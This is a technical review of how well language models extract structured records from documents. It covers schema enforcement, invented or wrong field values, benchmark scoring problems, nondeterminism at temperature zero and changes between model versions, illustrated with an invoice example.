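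| Document type | PDFs | Fields in schema | Valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 5 | 12 | 27 of 30 |
| Credit agreements | 10 | 13 | 40 of 60 |
| Research papers | 6 | 16 | 14 of 36 |
| Résumés | 7 | 31 | 26 of 42 |
| Company financial reports | 7 | 369 | 0 of 42 |

That makes 107 valid records, or 51%. The pass rate, which is the share of fields with an acceptable value, was only 4.6%, but it was 28.0% without the financial reports. The financial reports have such a large effect because an invalid record scores zero on all its fields, and their schema accounts for 84% of all the fields scored.

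A page limit lowers the pass rate further. Anthropic's API rejected all ten credit agreements for both Claude models because it did not accept PDFs over 100 pages. The other four models passed 84% of the fields on these documents, but the published pass rate for all six is 56.3%. Across all document types, 72.9% of the fields in valid records passed, although those records probably come from the easier documents.

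Of the 42 failures behind the zero for financial reports, 19 were empty replies and 20 were trailing commas that a lenient parser could have fixed. Some of the repaired records might still have broken the schema, but Ferguson and colleagues' strict parser rejected them before this could be checked. Trailing commas are rare in short records from recent models, but these results suggest that they reappear in very long ones.

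Ferguson and colleagues then repeated all 210 attempts with each provider's enforcement turned on. Valid records fell from 107 to 77. Most of this net loss of 30 came from a rejected schema rather than from constrained decoding. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, so valid résumé records fell from 26 to 0.

The remaining four come from opposite changes. The Claude models lost seven valid records on research papers, while the OpenAI and Google models together gained three on the document types other than résumés. Pass rates for the two most informative types show how much the effect varied:

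| Model | Credit agreements: prompt only | Credit agreements: enforced | Research papers: prompt only | Research papers: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% |

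GPT-5.2 benefited most. With a prompt alone, it returned a valid record for only one of the six research papers, and all its failures in the first round were empty replies. With enforcement, it passed 49 of 96 fields, so at least four of its records must have been valid.

Ferguson and colleagues suggest that enforcement can also make extracted values less accurate. GPT-5 dropped from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements, which they attribute to following a grammar competing with attention to the document. They did not test this explanation, and invalid records could explain the drop equally well. If two of the ten records were invalid and the other eight were as accurate as before, the pass rate would be 69.5%.

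They also propose, again without testing it, that a model working from a prompt can skip a difficult part of the schema, while enforcement makes it fill in everything. That may be true, but it cannot explain the lower count of valid records, because a record missing a required field is invalid in either mode.

They attribute the result on the financial reports to the records being too long, at about 24,400 tokens each. However, another table in the paper lists the output for these reports as 2,500 to 3,100 tokens. The number of fields may therefore matter more than the length of the output, but the study included only one large schema, which is not enough to tell.

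All six models date from 2025 and have newer successors, and providers can change their limits at any time, but the résumé result is still a useful warning. One request is enough to check whether a provider accepts a schema, and a team should do this before designing anything that depends on enforcement.

### Does enforcement make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made widely known the claim that enforcing an output format can lower the quality of a model's answers. It tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in ordinary text, in a format requested in the prompt, or in JSON mode, an older API setting. Stricter formats generally led to lower scores on reasoning. On classification, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved considerably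 in JSON mode at picking one of 49 diagnoses for a patient.

Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. Last Letter, one of the reasoning tasks, asks for the last letters of several names joined together. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so it had to answer before working anything out.

Schema enforcement can set the order of fields, but users have to check how. Anthropic keeps the schema's order but puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer. It also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

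JSON mode guarantees that the output is JSON but does not enforce a schema. Tam and colleagues tested schema enforcement on one model, GPT-4o mini. Its score fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on school arithmetic and from 82.9% to 81.8% on tracking shuffled objects, but rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on Last Letter. Scores varied by several points with the wording of the prompt, so these results are weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

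The company .txt, which makes Outlines, published a reply. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, points out that the prompts for JSON mode differed from those for ordinary text. One of them told the model only that it "must use the tool", without mentioning JSON or the names of the fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts:

| Task | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
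|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the conclusion that enforcement improves answers is less so, because the gain on Last Letter is about six questions out of 150 and Kurt's company sells enforcement technology.

Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and four enforcement tools. On all three tasks, the model scored at least as well with each tool as it did unconstrained, and the largest gain was 3.7 points. Geng's group also has a connection to one of the tools. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), an independent test, found however that enforcement lowered GPT-4o mini's scores on some tasks and had mixed results for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

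Most of these comparisons do not separate the effect of asking for JSON in the prompt from the effect of the mask blocking the model's preferred tokens. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) kept the prompt the same and switched only the mask on and off. They tested six open models on three reasoning tasks in four formats. The format had a significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations, and in 36 of those the prompt alone was enough to cause it. On average, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. The distortion that Park and colleagues described therefore accounts for the smaller part of the loss.

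Lee and colleagues also tested four small closed models. With JSON enforcement, their scores changed by the following number of percentage points compared with free text:

| Model | Graduate-level science | Competition maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −1.5 | +0.7 | −9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.0 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.5 | +4.7 | +7.6 |

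Only GPT-5 nano, the older of the two OpenAI models, had a large loss. Formats other than JSON can be much riskier. When an XML grammar constrained GPT-5.4 nano, its maths score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON, but they could not check this from outside.

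In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without structured output, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36 points lower with it. Haiku 4.5 had gained slightly in Lee and colleagues' tests. The paper argues that reasoning and formatting compete when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. Differences in the tasks or schemas might explain the conflicting Haiku results, but neither study tested this. The safest reading is that strong models lose little or nothing and that smaller models need testing on the actual task.

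Both 2026 studies measured reasoning, whereas extraction mostly involves finding and copying values. Lee and colleagues expect that simpler extraction tasks may show smaller effects. The extraction results from Tenckhoff and colleagues are consistent with this, since adding the full schema as an API setting barely changed the number of entirely correct records.

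## Wrong values in valid records

A valid record can have every value wrong, because a schema check does not compare values with the document.

### Five errors on one invoice

Each of these entries fits the Northgate schema:

| Error | Entry in the record | What the invoice has |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | `"purchase_order": "PO-2071"` | No purchase order number |
| Omitted value | `"invoice_number": ""` | INV-2071 |
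| Wrong one of several amounts | `"total_due": 1000.00` | 1,000.00 is the subtotal |
| Misread value | `"date": "2026-03-04"` | The same digits, meaning 3 April |
| Value in the wrong field | `"purchase_order": "INV-2071"` | INV-2071 is the invoice number |

The omitted value appears as an empty string because the schema allows null only for the purchase order number. A null purchase order number is correct for Northgate, but on another supplier's invoice it would hide an omission.

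Ferguson and colleagues count omissions and inventions separately because an omission loses true information and an invention adds false information. For example, an omitted purchase order number may delay a payment, but an invented one could match the invoice to somebody else's order.

Of the wrong values in the table, only PO-2071 does not appear on the page, so searching the document would catch it but not the subtotal or the misplaced invoice number. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), of the extraction company LlamaIndex, built a second, unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench*. They describe the typical failure on dense forms as inventing a value for a blank field. Models also put values in the wrong field on these forms, because many identifiers, dates and amounts share a format.

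### Required fields and invented values

Suppose the schema required `purchase_order` to be a string. Constrained decoding would then force the model to open a quotation mark, and the most likely text after `"purchase_order": "` is something that looks like a purchase order number. Making the field nullable allows the model to output null, but only if it gives null a high enough probability.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how much the format matters by asking 13 models questions that had no answer. One set of inputs consisted of social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and the models had to describe the replies. They answered in prose, in a JSON schema with a way out (null or "insufficient evidence") for every field, or in a schema with required fields and no way out. These are the shares of answers with invented content:

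| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused all 40 times and explained why in prose. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Refusing is honest, but a program that requires the schema would treat a refusal as a failed request.

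Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. This is convincing for GPT-5.5, which almost never invented anything until the schema allowed no other response, but less so for Sonnet and eight of the nine open models, which already invented an answer in at least 82% of the prose trials.

Whether the model invents a value also depends on the type of field. In a second test, the inputs were support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented a value for the customer's mood, a required enum, in all 20 trials. It never invented a required quotation, which could be any string, and instead wrote remarks such as "no quote available". On the Northgate invoice, a required string might come back as "not provided", which the accounting system would store as a purchase order number. If the currency were a required enum, the model could not enter a remark like this and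 would have to choose one of the listed values.

Allowing models to leave a field unanswered worked for GPT-5.5 and Opus, but not for smaller models. Usman also ran five open models with constrained decoding and a schema that permitted "insufficient evidence" or null. In 40 trials each, none of them used either option for the mood, themes or quotation they had to report. An instruction not to infer people's mood also did not help GPT-5.5 when the fields were required, although Usman ran only ten such trials per model.

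The test items are synthetic, and describing the mood of a crowd is a different task from copying a printed number. A missing purchase order number on an invoice may be easier for a model to detect. A team can test this on a few dozen invoices that lack one.

Using null for every missing value can also obscure whether a field is absent from the document or present but left blank. *EXSTRUCTINY* (Sibue, Muñoz Garza and colleagues, 2026) uses null for the first case and an empty string for the second. The benchmark contains 304 requests about 110 documents, and 41% of the requests ask for at least one missing item. On the machine-drafted requests, models scored lower on average when an item was missing.

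Scores also fell by nearly 27% when the request used different words from the document. A field called `amount_payable` may therefore be harder to fill than `total_due` if the invoice prints "total due". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5 out of 100 on a measure of text similarity.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

*The Structured Output Benchmark* compares validity with value accuracy for 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema. The texts were Wikipedia passages, checked transcripts of document pages and human transcripts of recorded meetings, so errors in reading scans or recognising speech would add to those below. The temperature was 0, and reasoning was turned off where possible. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

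| Source | Records | Average length in tokens | Best value accuracy | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 919 | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 82.5% |
| Images | 209 | 527 | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 54.6% |
| Audio | 115 | 7,373 | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 18.0% |

GPT-5.4 came first overall. Its output was valid 99.3% of the time and its value accuracy was 79.8%, but only 46.9% of its records were perfect. The last figure excludes audio, where almost no record from any model was perfect. Text makes up 93% of the weight in overall value accuracy, so the 79.8% is a poor measure of accuracy on the other two sources.

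Some errors are serious. In one meeting, the participants gave a target age of 15 to 35 years, and a model returned "25 to 35". Schema enforcement did little to prevent wrong values. Turning it on for three models changed value accuracy on the audio records by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

The scoring also makes the models look worse than they are. A value counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so "First of December" is marked wrong if the reference is "December 1st", and so is an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". In the meeting records, one reference value for a task is "Write baseline for prototype", which few people would word exactly that way.

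The same study also reports a score that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. On this score, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 46.4% on audio instead of 23.7%, and GPT-5.4 gets 88.7% on text instead of 82.5%. The paper attributes the low audio scores to the length of the transcripts, but differences in wording probably explain part of the drop.

Lists lower the scores further because the benchmark compares them position by position. Suppose an invoice has four line items and the model misses the first but copies the other three correctly. Each copied item is then compared with a different item, so the model gets no credit for any of the four. Comparing by position is reasonable for a sequence of events, but the order of line items rarely matters to an accounting system.

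An invalid record scores zero on all its values, and so does a text record with too many missing or extra fields. Some format errors therefore lower value accuracy in this benchmark.

JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, included its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. Gemini models also helped draft and check the reference answers, which may have given other Gemini models a small advantage.

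### ChatGPT in 2023

Early studies of ChatGPT found much lower accuracy, but on tasks somewhat different from filling in an invoice record. The most familiar of these is named entity recognition, in which a model finds the names in a text and labels each as a person, place, organisation or something else.

*Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 14 datasets. On a standard set of news articles, ChatGPT had an F1 score of 67.2 for finding names, compared with 94.6 for the best model trained on that task. It did far worse at finding pairs of names and the relation between them (4.5 against 73.0). It beat the trained models only at choosing a type for a name that the researchers had already marked.

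Li and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for its confidence in each answer, from 1 to 100. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its average confidence was between 0.74 and 0.96 on every task, for right and wrong answers alike:

| Task | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of a given name | 0.888 | 0.828 | 0.026 |
| Names in news articles | 0.864 | 0.785 | 0.204 |
| Relation between two given names | 0.868 | 0.839 | 0.460 |
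| Names and their relations | 0.760 | 0.764 | 0.745 |

The low ECE in the first row is largely a coincidence, because ChatGPT was right about 86% of the time on that task, close to the confidence it gave almost everywhere. On harder tasks, its accuracy fell but its confidence hardly changed. On the hardest task in the table, it was slightly more confident when wrong than when right.

ChatGPT's explanations seemed more trustworthy. Experts found at least 90% of them faithful to the source text on every dataset they checked, and *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) reports 91% to 96% for medical texts. But Li and colleagues' experts judged explanations only for correct answers, so their result does not show whether an explanation would help a reviewer spot a wrong answer. ChatGPT also judged its own reasons poorly. For event extraction, it approved all of them,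 while the experts approved 47.1%.

Han, Peng and colleagues (2023) examined extraction errors in *Is Information Extraction Solved by ChatGPT?*, and an expanded version covers GPT-4. Malformed answers were already rare, at about 1% or less on 13 of 14 tasks. On the four tasks where they counted GPT-4's errors by type, 29% of the 3,643 errors were items the model had missed, and only 1% were items that did not appear in the text.

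That last figure seems to contradict Usman's results, but the tasks differ. Han and colleagues asked for lists, and their prompt for names told the model to return an empty list if it found none. No field required a value, so the model was less likely to invent one.

### What newer models have changed

Scores on the older tasks have risen. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports an F1 of up to 85.0 for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on part of the news dataset where ChatGPT scored 67.2. The samples and prompts differ, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Missed names, wrong types and partly correct names each account for more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

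Results are much better on the tasks most similar to Northgate's. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 99.2 on receipts and invoices, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2. Both worked as agents that could run code and check their output. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97.1 with a single request. The matching is fairer than in the Structured Output Benchmark because the scoring program converts dates to one format and ignores the order of lists. The tasks are also easier than the Wikipedia questions, many of which require the model to combine facts from several passages. LlamaIndex's own product ranked first overall, though not on invoices.

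Long documents are still a problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 27.9 on those with more than 50 pages. On average, 84% of the values it returned were right, but it found only 27% of the values it should have. Most of its errors on these documents were omissions, which don't make a list invalid.

### Faulty labels and loose matching

Mistakes in the reference values matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 98% of fields right and 3% of the reference values are wrong, independently of the model's errors. Its measured accuracy is then about 0.98 × 0.97, or 95%, so its measured error rate is 5% when the true rate is 2%. The same mistakes would lower the score of a model that is right 60% of the time by less than two points.

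An error rate of 3% is realistic. About 3% of the text records in the Structured Output Benchmark were estimated to still contain errors after review, and the errors found were corrected. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports label errors of 6% to 21% in four datasets for a different task, judging whether a text is consistent with its source.

Han and colleagues suspected the same problem in extraction. In their first version, nearly a third of ChatGPT's errors were items that the annotators had not marked, and some of these may have been correct. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT's labels for names in the news articles matched the reference 69.0% of the time. When the model could choose its own labels, experts found 93.3% of its answers reasonable. The gap overstates the effect of bad reference labels, because "reasonable" is a lower bar than "correct" and the prompts differed.

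People still need to check reference answers written by models. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted 202 of the requests and answers for Sibue and colleagues, and reviewers made an average of 25.5 edits to each, including corrections to page numbers and positions. For real documents, Zhang and colleagues provisionally accept a value when several extraction systems agree on it. If every system read the Northgate date as 4 March, the benchmark could mark the correct date, 3 April, as an error.

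Sometimes an ambiguous schema causes the error. If an invoice has both an issue date and a delivery date, either could be a defensible value for a field called `date`. When systems disagreed for this kind of reason, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the field's description until the answers converged. Similarly, a description like "amount payable, including VAT" could help a model choose 1,200.00 over the subtotal.

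Looser matching keeps some correct answers from being marked wrong, but it can also accept wrong ones. Han and colleagues accepted an answer that was more than 50% similar to the reference if one contained the other. This rule accepts "The University of Michigan" for "University of Michigan", and it raised GPT-4's scores by 2 to 16.5 points. But it would also accept the VAT amount, 200.00, as the total due, because "1200.00" contains "200.00" and the two strings are 92% similar. The similarity measure that Sibue and colleagues used would give the subtotal 0.86 out of 1, since it differs from the total in only one of seven characters. They acknowledge that the measure suits numbers and dates poorly.

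A better solution is to choose a rule for each field. Ferguson and colleagues compare identifiers exactly, allow amounts a margin of 0.1% and use a language model to judge free text. For Northgate, that could mean requiring an exact match for the invoice number, date and total, and keeping a list of accepted spellings for the supplier's name.

### From fields to whole records

The gap between value accuracy and the share of perfect records widens as records get longer. With independent errors, a record of $n$ fields that are each right with probability $p$ is perfect with probability $p^n$. For 20 fields and 98% accuracy:

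$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

About one record in three then has at least one wrong value. For 95% of such records to be perfect, each field would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. A poor scan can spoil many fields at once, and a model that misreads one supplier's layout may do so on every invoice from that supplier. In 1,000 records with 20 fields each, an accuracy of 98% means 400 wrong values, but the number of perfect records depends on where they fall:

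| Where the 400 wrong values fall | Perfect records |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same record | 600 |
| Independently | about 668 |
| All in 100 poor scans, where each field is right 80% of the time | about 901 |
| All in 20 records that are wrong throughout | 980 |

GPT-5.4's results on the text records of the Structured Output Benchmark suggest that wrong values cluster somewhat in the same records. The model got 82.5% of values right. If errors were independent, 46% of records with four values would be entirely correct, and the share would be lower for records with more values. Most of the schemas contain lists of objects and so usually need more than four values, yet 48.6% of records were entirely correct.

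Clustered errors take less work to review if a reviewer can recognise the bad group. In the third row of the table, checking the 100 poor scans would find every error. The errors in the first row could all be in one field. If the date is wrong in 400 of the 1,000 records and everything else is right, value accuracy is still 98%. Reporting accuracy separately for each field would reveal the problem.

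## Why the same document can yield different records

A buyer who sends the Northgate invoice to a model twice may get an April date the first time and a March date the second. This can happen by chance even when the two requests are identical. It can also happen because of a small edit to the prompt or schema, or a new model version from the provider.

### Sampling

The newest models no longer let users lower the temperature, so most new pipelines have some unavoidable randomness. In the earlier date example, the model assigned April a probability of 0.73 and March 0.27. Two runs would then return the same date with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61, and ten runs would all return April only 4% of the time.

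As with value accuracy, small uncertainties in individual fields add up over a long record. If a record has 20 independent fields, and the model returns one value with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01 for each, two runs produce identical records only 67% of the time.

### Rounding at temperature zero

Identical requests sometimes produce different records even at a temperature of 0, where the system always takes the token with the highest logit. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the sum.

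In a hypothetical example, a computer keeps three significant digits. The logit for "4" (April) is the sum of 2.00 and four contributions of 0.004, so its exact value is 2.016. The logit for "3" (March) is 2.01.

| Order of addition | Logit for "4" | Logit for "3" | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from 2.00 and add the small numbers one by one | 2.00 | 2.01 | "3" (March) |
| Add the small numbers first, then 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.01 | "4" (April) |

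In the first row, the computer rounds 2.004 back to 2.00 four times and loses all four small numbers. In the second row, the small numbers add up to 0.016 before any rounding, and 2.016 rounds to 2.02. Real servers work in binary and usually keep more digits, so their errors are smaller and can change the chosen token only in a near-tie. The logits of 2 and 1 in the earlier example are much too far apart for that. Once one token changes, everything after it can change too.

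A graphics processor runs many calculations in parallel, but when a language model generates text, the order of addition normally doesn't depend on which core finishes first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) therefore argues that a common explanation for why the order of addition changes between two identical requests, that the processor adds results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong.

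According to the article, the cause is batching instead. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each processor core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. The date extracted from the Northgate invoice can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The order can also change with how the server divides a long prompt and how much of the prompt is already cached.

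To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The researchers then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slows the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the fastest fixed version.

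A customer of a closed model cannot install this fix, and setting a seed doesn't replace it, because a seed controls the random draws and not the additions. The experiment suggests that short records are less likely to differ between runs. The Northgate record would probably be complete before the 103rd token, and JSON leaves less room for harmless rewording than a biography. But a reasoning model may write thousands of hidden tokens before it starts the record, and a near-tie could occur at any of them.

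### Ten runs at supposedly deterministic settings

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, on eight multiple-choice tasks. They ran every task ten times with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. These are some of the results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| Task | Right in all ten runs | Right in at least one run | Same answer in all ten | Same text in all ten |
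|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| European history | 72.1% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 57.8% | 89.0% | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College maths | 44.0% | 88.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The last two columns differ so much because a model can word the same answer in many ways. The answer column is more relevant for extraction, since a parser removes differences in spacing and layout before anyone compares values.

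The study reports a gap of up to 70 points between best and worst performance. This gap compares the share of questions a model got right in at least one run with the share it got right in every run, as in the first two columns. No single run scored as high as the first figure or as low as the second. The accuracy of whole runs differed by 5 to 15 points on some tasks.

Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs were less stable. Llama 3 8B was deterministic when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations. But when they ran the same model through an API, it gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of the college maths questions. They could only speculate about the cause, but the result fits the batching explanation.

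These models are from 2023 and 2024. In a small 2025 test, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran the same task three times on GPT-5, which has no temperature setting. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements. Individual results can thus change even when the average is stable, which matters to a buyer who has to pay each invoice correctly.

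### Small changes to the request

Editing the prompt can shift the model's probabilities, whereas sampling and rounding leave them almost unchanged. If a new sentence lowers the logit for April from 2 to 0.5 while March stays at 1, March becomes more likely than April in every later run, at any temperature.

Early chat models were very sensitive to such edits. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitalisation of "Passage" or the separator after it, and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. On 53 classification tasks, GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The largest difference for the open model LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

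The problem persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so changing the format could change which of two models scored higher. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over several formats. This is also sensible for a team comparing models on its own invoices.

Newer models are still sensitive to changes in the prompt. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, concludes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but that their results still vary with phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

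**Field names** are part of the request as well. With constrained decoding, the model has to write each key before the value, and the key then influences the value like any other text. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this on seven small open models. Each model filled in a record with its reasoning and its answer to a maths problem. Le replaced the key `steps` with a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. The new key appeared either only in the schema that the software enforced or also in the schema shown in the prompt. Accuracy on school arithmetic changed as follows for four of the models:

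| Model | Neutral key | New key, enforced only | New key, enforced and in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.8% |

The 12-point drop for Llama 3.2 3B occurred when the prompt showed one key and the software forced another. When the two matched, the same model gained 8 points, and six of the seven models did better than with the neutral key. The mismatch is therefore a plausible cause, and a pipeline can avoid mismatches by generating the prompt and the enforced schema from the same file. On a harder set of maths problems, most of the effects were too small to be conclusive.

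The size of these effects won't carry over to invoice fields, which need no step-by-step solution, but the same mechanism applies, including to field order. If a schema asks for the supplier's country before the date, the model has already written "United Kingdom" when it interprets 03/04/2026, which can lead it to choose 3 April over March 4.

**Examples** in the prompt can help one model and harm another. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), one solved textbook example raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error on electricity-grid calculations by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. The paper suggests Gemini stayed too close to the numbers in the example. In extraction, a model could similarly copy the purchase order number from an example invoice into the record for an invoice that has none.

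**The order of the input** matters most when one request contains many items. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) arranged items with different labels in set patterns and found a gap of at least 40 points between the best and worst patterns for every model. For Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick, the gap was around 90 points. These patterns were designed to expose the problem, so a random order would usually hurt performance less.

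In *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), two open models had to sort up to 96 records into a nested JSON structure. They sometimes left out a record or put it in the wrong branch, but both solved every case when the input listed the records in the same order as the target structure. To reduce these errors, a team that sends several invoices in one request can put them in the order it wants the records back, or send one invoice per request.

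**Document layout** is the one factor the buyer does not control, because suppliers redesign their invoices. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small on 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices in six layouts modelled on those of real companies. Layout was the main factor in how difficult an invoice was. The study also compared 19 combinations of settings, such as temperature and top-p, and six ways of prompting. The settings made almost no difference, but the choice of prompt changed the F1 score by more than 19 points. The best prompts reached 97.6 for Gemini and 96.1 for Mistral-small.

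The best prompts contained three examples from some of the layouts, and Gómez and Sánchez tested those prompts on the other layouts, so part of the 19 points may come from which layouts were in the test. Their scores also leave out some failures that a buyer would count as errors, namely fields lost when software converted the PDFs to text, such as text in margins and images.

Still, the models handled unfamiliar layouts much better than older software did. An earlier system trained on the same collection of invoices had a precision of 91.9% on layouts it had seen in training and 67.2% on new ones.

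### A new model behind the same code

An extraction pipeline can also change when nobody at the company has touched it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1. Some results for GPT-4 are:

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
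| Code that passes its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Following an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Search agent's answers that match the reference | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Many readers took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed this. The study's first version counted code as a failure if it came with any extra text, and the June model had started to put its code in Markdown fences. The revised paper added the third row, which shows that the code itself had improved. The bracket test result has a similar explanation. The June model did use brackets, but it capitalised the first letter of the answer.

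The criticism of the prime number test is harder to settle. Chen and colleagues first tested only primes. AI as Normal Technology added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so both were about equally bad. The revised paper also includes composites, but the March model still scores 84.0%.

The choice of composites probably explains the difference. AI as Normal Technology excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, including even numbers, which are easy to recognise. The June model's 51.1% accuracy is about the same as always answering "composite" would give. The model had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

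AI as Normal Technology concludes that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the study contains no evidence of lost capability. This conclusion is convincing for the code results. However, as the article points out, the distinction is of little help to users whose software has stopped working.

### What pinned versions fix

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI offered both at once. A customer can pin a version by using its dated name, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Customers who had pinned the March version of GPT-4 would not have noticed the June changes until OpenAI withdrew the March version.

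Pinning a model version keeps the provider from swapping in a different model, but it doesn't prevent random sampling or the rounding differences caused by batching. Thinking Machines notes that results can also differ between processors and software versions, and a provider can replace both without renaming the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists dated updates to its models and API, so it is worth checking when records change unexpectedly.

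Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, but it may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 is getting exactly six months' notice before it shuts down on 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three months, from 14 October to 14 January. Versions now last longer than in 2023, when OpenAI kept them for only a few months. The oldest GPT-4o version on the current list dates from August 2024 and will have lasted 29 months when it shuts down.

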